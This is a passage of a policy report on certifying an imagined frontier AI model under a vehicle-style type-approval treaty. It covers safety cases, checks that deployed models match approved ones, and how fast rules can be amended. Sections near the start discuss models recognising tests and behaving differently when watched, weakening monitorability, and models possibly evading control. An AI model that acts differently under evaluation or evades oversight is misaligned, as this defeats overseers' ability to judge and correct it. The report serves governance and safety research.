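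In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) at OpenAI found the opposite gap, with all six models they studied doing worse in safety tests than in comparable real situations. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it the test's purpose did, and the correct purpose moved the results in the opposite direction from an incorrect one. M might therefore fail a test because it misunderstood the purpose, even if it behaved well in ordinary use.

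Anthropic's audits suggest that models' awareness of being tested often affects their choices. In 43 per cent of the audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, signals inside the model linked this awareness to a choice it made, up from 36 per cent for Opus 5.5. But cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, objects that the company gives little or no estimate of whether this made the behaviour better or worse, or by how much. Evaluators can also disagree about why models improve. Newer models behaved better after the Mythos 5 incident, but XenoSpectrum reports that AISI and Anthropic disagreed about whether training or awareness of the test explained the improvement.

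Volkswagen's engineers deliberately wrote software to detect the test, and investigators could look for it in the car. But M's developer might not have intended to cheat. Models learn from texts that include descriptions of AI tests, and later training can reward good behaviour in settings that resemble those tests. The resulting ability to recognise tests may be spread across many of the model's weights, with no separate piece of code to find. A law against cheating would deter a dishonest developer, but it would not help an honest one that had relied on the same misleading results as the authority.

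Road testing also has only a partial equivalent for M. It exposed Volkswagen because the software treated the measured drives as ordinary ones and the equipment measured the pollution directly. M's testers could imitate ordinary use more closely or study real conversations. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) lists simulated deployment, fixed tests, monitoring and adversarial audits among its methods, and acknowledges that each has gaps. Real use may reveal common faults quickly, but an authority can't reasonably wait for a terrorist to try M before deciding whether it is dangerous.

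Testers have also relied on models to write down their suspicions. This may not last, because models can now think more without writing it out. AISI found that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could solve, without written working, mathematics problems that would take a strong school competitor about 40 minutes. For earlier models, the figure was at most six minutes. The underlying report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), concludes that several of the properties that let overseers catch bad behaviour are weakening, some faster than expected.

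### What METR could and could not confirm

When tests are inconclusive, someone has to weigh the evidence, as METR did in its October review of the claims about misalignment in Anthropic's report. METR agreed that the risk was low, mainly because the models were too weak to cause a catastrophe, and gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. It could not rule out misalignment, and it was not confident that the report's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one.

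METR's reason for its conclusion matters as much to a certificate as the conclusion itself. If M passed because it was too weak to do serious harm, the certificate would lose its basis as M's abilities grew. Such growth might weaken the case for the certificate less if M passed because its safeguards were strong or its aims were well understood.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) call their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* "relatively lightweight". They based it solely on Anthropic's internal report, whereas a technical service measures the headlamp itself rather than relying on the manufacturer's account. Anthropic had the right to veto publication or redact the review, but it made no redactions, and METR did not change its conclusions.

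Anthropic's February 2026 report argued that the risk from models automating research was very low. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* also found that the report did not adequately support this conclusion. An assessor who can accept a conclusion and still find the argument for it too weak is useful to an authority, but the authority would need a rule for models that probably pass but have poor evidence, a case that has no equivalent in headlamp approval.

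### Safety cases instead of pass marks

M's developer could instead submit a safety case, as manufacturers must for automated driving. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) divides a safety case into claims, evidence, and the arguments that connect them.

Suppose the developer claims that M's public service will not give a beginner serious help with a nerve agent. It argues that M's filters block such requests, and that the developer closes the account of anyone who keeps trying to get around them. Its evidence is that experts needed 60 hours to defeat the filters, and that in trials the developer closed nine out of ten attackers' accounts within two hours.

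One assessor might accept this, because few beginners are as skilled or persistent as the experts. Another might object that an attacker can open new accounts, or that somebody could publish a working method for others to copy. They would disagree despite having the same evidence and making no obvious mistake. The authority could ask for a trial with repeated accounts, but the assessors would still disagree on some questions, such as how many people would attempt this at all.

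Anthropic has already published documents of this kind. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) found a very low but not fully negligible risk, and came with one review by Anthropic's own staff and another by METR. A forum post, *Summary and comments on Anthropic's pilot sabotage risk*, describes the pilot as the first time a developer had made something like a safety case for a model.

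The misalignment section of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues from eight main claims, including that the company has considered the relevant threats well enough and that catastrophic harm from unknown, pervasive misalignment is "somewhat likely to be mitigated". One limitation the report lists is that models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes. This format is more informative than a simple pass, because readers can see which claims the argument depends on. But an authority would still have to decide whether "somewhat likely" was good enough for a certificate.

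Lee and colleagues explain why safety cases are harder to write for AI than for aircraft or nuclear plants. Engineers in those fields start from a precise specification and largely know how the parts can fail, whereas AI developers discover a model's abilities after training it. The researchers propose common templates and a registry of verified cases, which would make it easier to compare M with other models and find missing evidence.

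Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, thinks it is too early to talk of verification. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), she argues that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control, and that companies' claims are too imprecise to verify or disprove. She wants evaluators to investigate the major questions and publish as much of their evidence as possible, so that other scientists can judge the evaluators too. An approval authority could make such publication a condition of its certificate, but it would have to allow some redactions, since a full account of a successful attack on M's filters would help other attackers.

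### What an authority could certify now

An authority could already certify some narrow statements about M's safeguards and hacking ability. It could specify which dangerous requests M's filters must block and how many hours they must withstand attacks by a qualified team. It could also build practice networks and test whether M breaks into them with given tools and a fixed amount of computation. It could repeat each test often enough to get a stable result. The certificate would have to state the tools, time and number of attempts. It should expire within months because attackers' methods improve.

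It might also certify that a model lacks a particular dangerous ability, if skilled testers had tried hard to bring it out and the model still failed by a wide margin. This would work best for models well behind the frontier. M is at the frontier, where tests are more likely to saturate, so a narrow failure would be only weak evidence that it lacks the ability.

For biological weapons, the authority could certify M's refusals and its resistance to specified attacks, but not that M adds no serious risk. The authority does not know how test scores relate to success in a real laboratory, and it cannot run a realistic trial of the worst outcome.

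Misalignment is the furthest from certifiable. There is no agreed test for whether a model will evade control, the behaviour may be too rare to appear in a few thousand runs, and M may behave differently when its inputs look like a test. An authority could still examine a safety case and decide whether to allow the release. It should publish that decision as a judgement, with reasons and any dissent, separately from the certificate for the requirements that M has measurably met.

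## How would anyone check that the deployed model is the approved one?

An authority examines one version of a product, but customers use copies made later. Conformity of production is the part of vehicle approval that keeps those copies the same as the approved version. Anyone who has the weights of M, the imagined AI model, can copy them perfectly, but this doesn't remove the need for such checks. Users of a hosted model receive only its answers, and these can change even when the approved weights stay the same.

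### How authorities check a factory

Schedule 1 of the United Nations' 1958 Agreement requires the authority to satisfy itself, before granting an approval, that the manufacturer can keep production true to the approved type. The authority can send its own inspectors or a technical service. If the factory is abroad, the authority can rely on a statement from its counterpart there, provided that country applies the same regulation. It may also accept a certificate under ISO 9001, an international standard for quality management.

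The authority and the manufacturer then agree on a control plan for each approval, which lists the tests and how often to run them. A headlamp maker might measure the beams of a few lamps from every batch. It must check that the results stay stable apart from normal variation, and keep records of them for an agreed period of up to ten years. If a sample fails, the maker must test more lamps and correct its production.

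The authority reviews these controls at least every three years, and sooner if its risk assessment calls for it, for instance because another country has complained about the product. The inspector can read the test records and may pick lamps at random for testing. If the controls look unsatisfactory, the inspector must send samples to the technical service.

This procedure mainly catches variation between units. A mould wears out or a supplier sends poor plastic, and some lamps come out worse than the ones the laboratory measured. The inspector can therefore learn something about the rest of a batch by testing a few samples.

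### What can differ when the weights are the same

A cryptographic hash, a short string computed from a file, could replace most of this sampling for the weights. The same file always gives the same hash, and changing even one weight gives a different one. The authority could record the hash of M's weights at approval, and an inspector could later hash any stored copy and compare the two.

But the developer might run a different file from the one it shows the inspector. Companies often compress a model by storing each weight with fewer digits, which saves memory and computing time but slightly changes the answers. Users would struggle to notice the difference. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) trained software to tell the answers of four models from those of their compressed versions. It was right about half the time, no better than guessing.

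Someone may also change the instructions or filters around the model. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) reports three cases in 2025 in which altered system instructions reached Grok users, two of them blamed on rogue employees. An assessment before approval, like the one Schedule 1 requires for factories, could examine who can make such changes and who reviews them.

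Even the software that runs the weights can affect a model's behaviour. In *The Silent Hyperparameter*, Pape, Evertz and Schönherr (2026) ran the same open-weight models on six serving programs with the same settings and hardware. In the most extreme case, a small reasoning model scored 78.5 per cent on school mathematics problems with one program and 61.9 per cent with another, and its vulnerability to jailbreaks varied by 8.9 percentage points. A larger model's scores on the same problems differed by only 0.1 points. All the models were far smaller than M, but the results show that a deployed model can behave differently from the approved one even when their hashes match.

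Finally, the service can develop faults. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes three that overlapped in August and September 2025:

- From 5 August, Anthropic's system sent some requests for its Claude Sonnet 4 model to servers set up for much longer conversations. This affected 0.8 per cent of requests at first and 16 per cent in the worst hour, after a routine change to how the company spread traffic among its servers. About 30 per cent of the people using Claude Code, its programming tool, had at least one message misrouted.
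- From 25 August, a wrong setting occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers.
- At about the same time, new code triggered a bug in a compiler, the software that translates programs for a particular chip. As a result, a model could overlook the most probable next word.

The second and third faults were in the software that selects words, so a hash of the weights would have matched throughout. Anthropic's own evaluations also did not detect the decline, partly because its models often recover from isolated mistakes. The company's privacy rules kept engineers from reading many of the conversations that had gone wrong.

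### How often services differ from the reference

Outsiders have found many more differences among companies that host other developers' models. In the summer of 2024, Gao, Liang and Guestrin tested 31 commercial services offering Llama models, and 11 gave a different pattern of answers from the weights Meta had published (*Model Equality Testing*, 2024).

In *One Token Is Enough*, Bruckner (2026) used a cheaper test. He repeatedly asked 165 models for trivial one-word answers, such as a random number between 1 and 100. Models strongly favour certain answers, and one answered 42 every time. He then compared 34 pairs of companies serving the same model. In ten of these pairs, the two companies' answers differed more than the answers in the most similar 5 per cent of pairs of different models. Even GPT-4 answered noticeably differently on OpenAI's service and on Microsoft's Azure. Bruckner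 does not allege fraud, because updated weights or permitted compression could also explain such differences.

Unofficial resellers look much worse. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested 24 services from three sellers that offer well-known models without the developers' permission, and 11 failed an identity check. A Google model that answered 84 per cent of medical questions correctly on the official service answered only about 37 per cent correctly through the resellers. *Behavioral Consistency and Transparency Analysis on Large Language Model API Gateways* (Lin, Wan and colleagues, 2026) also reports undisclosed model substitutions among ten commercial gateways, which give customers access to several developers' models through one account.

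These results suggest that M's certificate should name every company allowed to serve M, and that inspectors should check each of them. They provide little evidence about whether M's developer would cheat on its own service.

### Five ways to check

| Check | What it proves | Access needed | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hash | A stored file is the approved one | The developer's servers | Whether that file answers users |
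| Hardware attestation | A server started with the approved weights and software | Suitable chips and the developer's cooperation | Requests sent to other servers |
| Comparison of outputs | The answers still follow the approved pattern | An account and a trusted reference | Small or occasional changes, and their cause |
| Log inspection | What the developer recorded | A legal right to see the logs | Anything left out or falsified |
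| Unannounced sampling | How the service treated the inspector's requests | Ordinary accounts | Rare faults and private versions |

**Hardware attestation** goes further than a hash because it covers what a server loads. The model runs in a sealed part of the processor, and the chip signs a record of the software loaded at start-up. An outsider can check the signature against the chip maker's key. The authority then relies more on the chip maker and less on the developer.

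The performance loss from confidential computing seems bearable. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) found that a well-configured system lost only about 1–3 per cent of its output, though a poorly configured one could lose 30–40 per cent. Asad and Grunseid work for a company in this field and did not test whether the protection holds against attack. At least one developer, Cohere, already offers attestation to customers, as its *Remote Attestation* explains.

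According to *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey of the field, sealed hardware of this kind is not designed to withstand attacks by someone with physical access. M's developer or its cloud provider would have that access. Attestation also usually describes a server at one moment. *AIR v1* (2026), a draft for an internet standard, proposes that the sealed system sign a receipt for every answer, naming the model that produced it. An inspector could then treat any answer without a valid receipt as suspect.

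Attestation could also link the approval test to the product on sale. In *Attestable Audits*, Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues built a prototype that runs safety tests inside sealed hardware, so that users can verify that they are talking to a model that passed. The developer's weights and the auditor's test questions can both stay secret. A purely mathematical proof of which model answered would not rely on the chip, but according to MIRI's *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, producing one slows the model by several orders of magnitude.

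**Comparing outputs** needs less cooperation. The most sensitive method uses the probabilities a model assigns to possible next words, which some services report. Chauvin and colleagues sent the letter "x" to 189 services every hour for more than four months and looked for lasting shifts in these probabilities. In laboratory trials, the method could detect a single step of fine-tuning. On the real services, it found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in open-weight models, but no provider confirmed any. Only 23 per cent of the services the team could reach through one large marketplace reported probabilities, so the authority would have to require M to report them as a condition of approval.

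Bruckner's method needs only the text a model produces. With its full set of questions, it can be tuned to reject 7.3 per cent of genuine models and accept 7.3 per cent of substitutes. Those error rates are low enough to prompt an inspection but far too high to justify withdrawing a certificate. Bruckner also had to exclude models that always reason before answering, and M may be one of them.

Every comparison needs a trusted reference. Gao and colleagues could test Llama services because Meta had published the weights, but only M's developer has M's weights. The authority could keep its own copy, though someone might steal it, or the developer could keep the approved version running on a sealed server that inspectors can query. Cai and colleagues ran their own copies of two models and found that commercial services never exactly matched them, even with random word choice switched off. The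 authority would therefore have to set a tolerance for differences between the approved and deployed versions, as the lamp regulation does for random samples.

A dishonest provider could also recognise the test questions and send only those to the genuine model, as Volkswagen's software recognised the emissions test. Or it could use a cheaper version for some requests. When Cai and colleagues took a fifth of the answers from a compressed model, Gao and colleagues' test did no better than chance. Anthropic's misrouting affected less than a fifth of requests even in its worst hour.

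**Logs** can reveal such partial changes because they cover all requests, including those the inspector did not send. The developer could record which weights, instructions and filters handled each request without storing the conversation, which would protect users' privacy and make the records easier to keep for years. But *AIR v1* notes that ordinary logs are often unsigned, so a developer could alter them unnoticed. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) proposes that operators declare what each job on their computers is for and that secure hardware certify the logged data for later checks. Inspectors would still have to check that no large job went undeclared.

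**Unannounced sampling** comes closest to what users experience. An inspector with ordinary accounts in several countries could repeat some of the approval tests, such as checking whether M still refuses dangerous requests. If a fault affects 0.8 per cent of requests, as Anthropic's did at first, the inspector needs about 370 requests for a 95 per cent chance of encountering it at least once. The inspector must also notice that the answer is wrong. The requests should come from separate conversations, because Anthropic's system tended to keep a conversation on the same server.

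### How often to inspect M

The three-year limit in Schedule 1 would be far too long for M, which its developer might replace within that time. If a lasting change happens at a random time, inspections every three years would leave it undetected for eighteen months on average. A better arrangement would be an on-site inspection every three months, unannounced sampling every month and an automated comparison every hour.

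Quarterly visits would cut the average delay to about six weeks. They would also roughly suit the pace of change, since Chauvin and colleagues observed 0.86 suspected changes per service per year. At that rate, monthly visits would usually find nothing new, though the figure comes mostly from companies hosting open-weight models, and M might change more often. At each visit, inspectors would check hashes, examine the logs and compare recent changes with those the developer had declared. After a year with no problems found, the authority could extend the interval to six months.

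Visits alone would miss many temporary faults. Anthropic's misrouting lasted thirty days, from 5 August until the company deployed a fix on 4 September. A quarterly visit would have about a one-in-three chance of falling within a period that long. The monthly samples would raise that chance, and the developer's control plan could require it to test the live service continuously, as Anthropic promised to do after its faults.

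Chauvin and colleagues estimate that the hourly comparison costs 14 cents a year for one service, at the prices of a 2025 OpenAI model. Their method compares one day's answers with the next day's, so it should reveal a large change within about a day. But a developer could make many small changes without triggering an alarm, so the authority should also compare each month's readings with those taken at approval.

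### Correcting a hosted model

When inspectors find a fault in a vehicle part, Schedule 1 requires the authority to make sure that production conforms again as quickly as possible, though Article 4 gives the manufacturer three months before it loses the approval. M's developer should not need that long. OpenAI withdrew its flattering GPT-4o update within days, and every user of the hosted service got the older version back without doing anything.

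Finding the cause can take much longer than removing it. Users began to complain about Claude in early August 2025, but Anthropic opened its investigation only at the end of the month. It undid one change on 2 September and another on 4 September, but the reversals did not cover all affected models until at least 12 September. By 16 September the routing fix had reached Anthropic's own services and Google's cloud, but had not yet reached Amazon's. An order to withdraw M would likewise have to reach every company that serves it.

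The authority could require the developer to keep the last approved version ready and to show, in a yearly drill, that it can restore it everywhere within 24 hours. Restoring it works if a later change caused the fault. If the approved version itself is dangerous, there may be no safe version to restore, and the developer would have to suspend M or switch off the dangerous function. Suspending M could also do harm if, say, a hospital relied on it, so the authority should require only the dangerous function to be switched off when that is enough.

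### Approving weights that nobody can recall

If the developer publishes M's weights, anyone can use a hash to check that a download is the approved file. But people who download it don't have to run it unchanged. The authority could inspect companies that host M commercially, but not everyone who runs it on their own machines.

It also could not undo the release. The developer can delete the file from its website, and other websites can block files with the same hash, but changing a single weight changes the hash and leaves the model's abilities practically the same. Copies on private disks would remain in any case. Withdrawing the certificate would stop law-abiding companies from offering M, but people who wanted it for an attack could keep using it.

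Approving published weights is therefore close to permanent, so the authority should demand stronger evidence than for a hosted service. It should run the worst-case tests without safeguards and require M to fail the most dangerous tasks by a wide margin. If the evidence on a catastrophic danger remains unclear, the authority should approve M only as a hosted service. A few months of hosted use could reveal faults while the developer can still correct them, although it would provide little evidence of what M can do without its safeguards.

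A strict rule has drawbacks too. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) argues that restricting access to models may undermine the safety it is meant to protect. The Llama study partly supports this, because published weights let outsiders check what companies were serving. Refusal would also achieve little if equally capable weights were already public. The authority should therefore judge how much danger M would add beyond that of the models people can already download.

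Developers may eventually have an option between hosting a model and publishing its weights. *The Open-Weight Paradox* describes sealed hardware that could run a model on a user's own device without revealing its weights, and controls that would prevent secret copying. The developer might then be able to disable M remotely, though users could no longer study or alter it freely. But users would have physical access to the chips, and this hardware is least able to resist physical attacks.

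## Could the rules be amended fast enough?

Even if inspectors can check that M, the imagined AI model, is the approved version, the rule it was approved under may be out of date. M's successors will be more capable, attackers will find new tricks, and some tests will become too easy. The 1958 Agreement has a procedure for updating vehicle regulations, and its record gives some idea of how quickly forty states could revise a regulation for M.

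### From draft to binding rule

An amendment starts in one of WP.29's working parties, such as GRVA for automated vehicles. Government experts negotiate the text there, and industry groups take part without a vote. The finished text goes to WP.29, which meets three times a year, and the treaty's committee votes on it.

Under the United Nations text, each state that applies the regulation has one vote. At least half of these states must be present, and four-fifths of those voting must agree. The required majority used to be two-thirds, according to OICA.

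UNECE then notifies the states, which have six months to object. If more than a fifth of those applying the regulation object, the amendment fails. Otherwise it binds all of them, including any that voted against it. A state can decline to apply a new regulation, but it can avoid an amendment only by giving a year's notice and ceasing to apply the whole regulation.

If all forty states in a treaty on M voted, any nine could defeat an amendment at either stage. In the vehicle system, the European Union can cast up to 27 votes, so an amendment it opposes is unlikely to pass.

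Votes are rarely that close. When the committee voted on one amendment to UN Regulation 171, which covers driver assistance, 41 of the 61 parties applying the regulation were present and all voted in favour, GlobalAutoRegs reports. They had presumably settled their differences in the working party.

Transitional provisions can keep old approvals acceptable for a time after an amendment becomes binding. When states tightened a regulation on steering, for example, they had to accept approvals first issued before September 2019 until September 2021. GlobalAutoRegs records that OICA still thought the dates were too early, because manufacturers were developing vehicles to meet the previous version, which was very recent.

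### Three changes, timed

| Change | First formal step | Vote or final rule | Binding | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN: automated lane keeping at up to 130 km/h | September 2020 | June 2022 | 4 January 2023 | 27 months |
| UN: manoeuvres that driver assistance starts itself | 5 July 2024 | March 2025 | 26 September 2025 | Just under 15 months |
| US: adaptive headlamps | 2013 | February 2022 | February 2022 | More than 8 years |

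The first amendment changed UN Regulation 157, which originally let a car drive itself in its lane at up to 60 km/h. Germany proposed raising the limit to 130 km/h, and GlobalAutoRegs' *ALKS* (2020) shows why this took so long. Most of the states that spoke supported the proposal, but Switzerland objected that it was revising its traffic rules based on the lower speed. Japan, Canada and the United States did not support the proposal either. A special group then worked on how far ahead the car's sensors must reach, what distance the car must keep and how it should react to a driver coming the wrong way. The group hoped to finish by September 2021 but needed several more months.

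The second amendment went faster. It allowed driver assistance to start some manoeuvres itself and to skip some requests for drivers to put their hands on the wheel. No state objected during the six months (United Nations, 2025). By 2026 the working party had adopted a draft of the next series of amendments to the same regulation, though Norway had reservations.

In both cases, about six and a half months passed between the vote and the date the amendment became binding. The total times differed because drafting took 21 months for lane keeping and eight for driver assistance. States also need time to study a text before they vote. The final driver-assistance proposal was dated 17 December 2024, so a nearly finished text took more than nine months to become binding. A treaty on M with the same procedure could hardly be faster, even if its experts agreed immediately.

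Both proposals also came before the regulations they would amend took effect. Regulation 157 entered into force four months after Germany submitted its proposal, and Regulation 171 eleven weeks after the first proposal to change it. Experts can therefore start on the next version early, but states then have to apply a rule that its drafters already want to change.

New regulations take longer still. *UNECE GRVA Adopts Draft Global Regulation on Automated Driving Systems* (Connected Automated Driving, 2026) describes a decade of groundwork and two years of intensive drafting before the working party adopted the draft regulation.

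### The American pace

The United States can change its vehicle standards without other countries' consent, but it is often slower. In 2013, Toyota asked NHTSA to allow adaptive headlamps (Laforest, 2022, *NHTSA finalizes rule allowing adaptive driving beam headlights on new vehicles*). NHTSA proposed a rule in October 2018 and issued the final version in February 2022, after Congress ordered it to. The American safety standards for electric vehicles took nearly 20 years to develop, according to the GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Agile Regulation for Auto Safety and Innovation*.

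In The Verge's *There's no driving test for self-driving cars in the US* (September 2022), Daniel Hinkle of the American Association for Justice, a trade group for trial lawyers, estimates that a new element of the federal standards takes 10 to 15 years to come into effect. The group's members sue manufacturers, so they may gain if the public thinks regulation is too slow to protect people.

Official figures suggest that a rule can take 10 to 15 years, but not every rule does. In *Traffic Safety* (2022), Congress's audit office, GAO, examined 22 rules that laws passed in 2012 and 2015 required NHTSA to write. By April 2022 NHTSA had finished six. Those with a legal deadline were between about five months and nearly six years late. A rule on seat belts in coaches took about four years, partly because NHTSA had made it a priority before Congress asked for it. A rule on side-impact testing of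 child seats had already taken more than ten years, because researchers had to develop a new crash test and dummy.

GAO's explanations would apply to an AI regulator too. Besides complexity, officials blamed changing political priorities and a shortage of staff. One rule, on notifying owners of recalls, fell behind partly because the staff writing it were also handling the huge recall of Takata airbags. An AI regulator might have to take staff off drafting rules whenever a model caused a serious incident.

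Courts can also slow rulemaking. The legal scholars Mashaw and Harfst argue that defeats in court helped push NHTSA from writing rules towards recalls by the mid-1980s. When the agency returned to rulemaking, it mostly required wider use of existing technology. AI regulators could similarly save time by adopting tests that leading developers already use, but they would then depend on those developers to notice new dangers.

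NHTSA can move faster when it only removes requirements. According to Covington, in June 2026 it published 14 final rules deleting obsolete text, which it had proposed in May 2025. A bill in Congress would require it to review all its standards every four years, which would help with obsolete text but would be far too slow for AI.

The comparison with the UN isn't entirely fair, because the American times are counted from an outsider's request and the UN times from a government's formal proposal. Both UN examples also had strong backing. Still, the UN examples suggest that needing many countries' consent doesn't have to make rulemaking slower than it is in one country.

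The effect of slow rulemaking depends on the approval system. In the United States, a manufacturer can usually sell a new technology that no standard covers. By contrast, Gray Center (2025) argues that slow type approval has held back automated vehicles in many countries. A product can also comply with an old rule that no longer controls the hazard well. Most new American headlamps use LEDs, which are bluer than halogen lamps and at least four times as bright. The Regulatory Review's *The Foggy State of Regulating Headlight Brightness* (2026) says that the federal limit may not deal with them effectively. M could likewise pass an outdated test and enter forty countries with a valid certificate.

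### Fourteen releases during one amendment

AI developers work much faster than either system. The timeline below shows the driver-assistance amendment, the faster of the two UN examples, alongside the main language models that OpenAI and Anthropic released while it was under way.

| Stage of the amendment | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| **5 July to 16 December 2024:** drafting | GPT-4o mini (18 July), o1-preview (12 September), o1 (5 December) | Updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet (22 October), Claude 3.5 Haiku (4 November) |
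| **17 December 2024 to 25 March 2025:** final proposal and vote | o3-mini (31 January), GPT-4.5 (27 February) | Claude 3.7 Sonnet (24 February) |
| **26 March to 26 September 2025:** six months for objections | GPT-4.1 (14 April), o3 and o4-mini (16 April), gpt-oss (5 August), GPT-5 (7 August) | Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 (22 May), Claude Opus 4.1 (5 August) |

That makes fourteen releases, nine from OpenAI and five from Anthropic, counting models released together as one. Six of them came during the objection period, when the text was final. Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 three days after the amendment became binding. By 11 December 2025, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 were also out. By late 2026 the companies had moved on to models such as Fable 5.2 and GPT-6 Astra.

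Not all fourteen releases would have required an amendment. GPT-4o mini, for example, was a smaller and cheaper model, and a good test would have worked on it without changes, just as the headlamp regulation works for most new designs.

The main problem is a release that makes the test itself unsuitable. Suppose states had proposed a rule in July 2024 that tested models with short answers. Ten weeks later, OpenAI released o1-preview, which spent much longer working through a problem before it answered. By the time the rule became binding, both companies were selling models that did much better when given more time, and the official test would have underestimated them. An amendment to fix this, started the day o1-preview came out and moving at the same pace, would have taken effect in December 2025.

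### An exemption for new technology

The 1958 Agreement has a quicker route for products that the drafters did not foresee. Under Schedule 7, a state can approve a product whose new technology conflicts with a regulation, as follows:

1. The state may grant a provisional approval at once, valid only on its own territory. Other states that apply the regulation can choose to accept it.
2. The state sends the treaty's committee a file that explains the conflict and includes test results showing at least an equivalent level of safety.
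3. The committee considers the file at its next session, if it arrived at least three months earlier. It can authorise the exemption by a four-fifths vote, refuse it or send the question to a working party.
4. After an authorisation, states have one month to object. If no more than a fifth of those applying the regulation do so, the exemption stands.
5. The other states must then accept the approval, except those that have notified their disagreement or said they won't accept it yet.

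Any time limit on the exemption must be at least 36 months. The state that asked for it must propose an amendment to the regulation by the working party's next session or withdraw the exemption. This stops a government from using exemptions to avoid changing the rule.

With three sessions a year, the procedure takes a little over four months if the file arrives just before the deadline, and up to about nine if it arrives just after. To use the procedure for M, the developer would have to show equivalent safety, and a test designed for older models might be a poor basis for comparison.

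The minimum of 36 months makes sense for a carmaker, which needs years of sales to recover the cost of a design, but M would probably have several successors within that time. If the committee refuses the exemption, the home state may withdraw its provisional approval, but only with six months' notice and at least a year after granting it. An AI version would need much shorter limits and a power to suspend approval immediately.

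Schedule 7 also helps only when a rule is too strict for a new product. If a new attack defeats M's filters, states need to make the rule stricter, and the treaty's amendment procedure has no emergency track for that. An AI treaty could let the committee add a temporary test within two weeks by a simple majority. The test would lapse after six months unless four-fifths of the states confirmed it. Some states would have to enforce a test they had voted against, and others might use the procedure to delay a foreign competitor. A short time limit and published evidence would reduce both risks.

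### Stable goals and a faster annex

States could put the goals in a regulation that rarely changes and the test methods in an annex that changes often. The regulation might require that M give beginners no serious help with a nerve agent, while the annex specified which questions to ask, which tools to provide and how long to try.

The 1958 Agreement has different amendment procedures for its different parts, and the most general parts are the hardest to change. An amendment to the main treaty text fails if a single state objects within nine months, and otherwise takes effect three months later. An amendment to the schedules, which contain the procedures common to all regulations, needs a unanimous vote and six months without any objection, and takes effect three months after that. In 2025 no state objected to an amendment to Schedule 5, on sharing approval documents, according to the United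 Nations' *Entry into Force of an Amendment to Schedule 5 of the Agreement* (2025). Nine months still passed between the UN's receipt of the text in March and the date it could take effect in December.

An AI treaty could add a level of rules below the regulations that could be amended faster. If a technical committee met online every month, decided by a two-thirds majority and allowed thirty days for objections, it could change a test within about two months of the draft being finished.

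The drawback is that governments would have less say over what they had agreed to. A harder test can make M fail even though the goal hasn't changed, so the experts who write the tests would partly decide how much risk is acceptable. Where states can specify the acceptable level of risk, the regulation should therefore set it and let the committee change only how testers measure it. For dangers such as misalignment, where nobody can yet specify that level precisely, states should keep the decision themselves.

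A fast committee would also need representatives who could vote without new instructions each time. The EU currently agrees its position before each WP.29 session. For the March 2025 session, the Council of the EU decided which proposals the Union should support. Governments would have to give their experts a standing mandate, which parliaments might not like.

### Borrowing someone else's rules

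States could refer to technical standards from bodies such as ISO, the International Organization for Standardization, instead of writing tests into the treaty. A rule that cites a specific edition of a standard can become outdated. The treaty text of 2016 accepts certificates under the 2008 edition of ISO 9001, the quality-management standard, though ISO had replaced that edition in 2015. Citing whichever edition is current avoids this problem, but it lets a private body change the law without a vote by any government.

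Companies often supply much of the expertise on standards committees, and readers usually have to pay for the finished text. WP.29 has not settled how to use private standards, and the agenda the United Nations published for its November 2025 session still had an item on referring to them. This route may not be fast, since an ISO standard typically takes about three years. A test collection maintained by public AI institutes would probably be quicker, and easier for governments to control.

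Governments could also **delegate power** to an executive body. The EU's legislature sets the main requirements for vehicles and lets the European Commission update technical details. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2022/1398* (2022), for example, adapted EU law to changes in UN Regulations. The AI Act similarly lets the Commission change the computation threshold for models with systemic risk.

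Rule changes can be slow even when they are delegated. UN Regulation 171 took effect in September 2024, but the EU measure that added it to the Union's vehicle-safety law came into force only in September 2025, according to NQA's *EU Regulation 2025/1122* (2025). Delegation also depends on institutions that forty unrelated states don't share. In the EU, the European Parliament and the member states can block a delegated act, and courts can annul it. States without such safeguards would probably be reluctant to let an international office decide which models they must admit.

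A **code of practice** can be faster because it needs no treaty vote. Independent experts began drafting the EU's code for general-purpose AI in September 2024 and published it in July 2025. But companies can refuse to sign, as Meta did, and a broadly worded code lets two authorities reach different conclusions about the same model. A code would therefore be a weak basis for requiring a third country to accept a certificate. It would be more useful for trying out a test for a few months before states made the test compulsory.

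### Approvals that expire

A new rule has little effect if old approvals stay valid for years. M's certificate could expire after twelve months, and the developer would have to pass the current tests to renew it. Vehicle regulators already limit certificates for cybersecurity and software-update procedures to three years. Automatic expiry would mostly replace transitional dates, and the authority would not have to prove that M was dangerous before retesting it.

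Expiry makes planning harder for everyone who depends on M. A hospital could lose a service because the authority had too few testers, even if nothing was wrong with the model. A certificate should therefore stay valid while the authority considers a renewal application filed on time, unless there is evidence of a serious danger.

Expiry works only if somebody updates the tests. If the committee cannot agree on new ones, M's developer will pay each year to pass a test from which the authority learns little.

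### Why speed strains mutual recognition

A state accepts a foreign certificate because it knows and has accepted the rule behind it. Every amendment changes what the certificate means, and the six-month objection period gives governments time to decide whether they can still accept it. Shortening that period would make the rules more current but give governments, especially those of small countries, less time to understand them.

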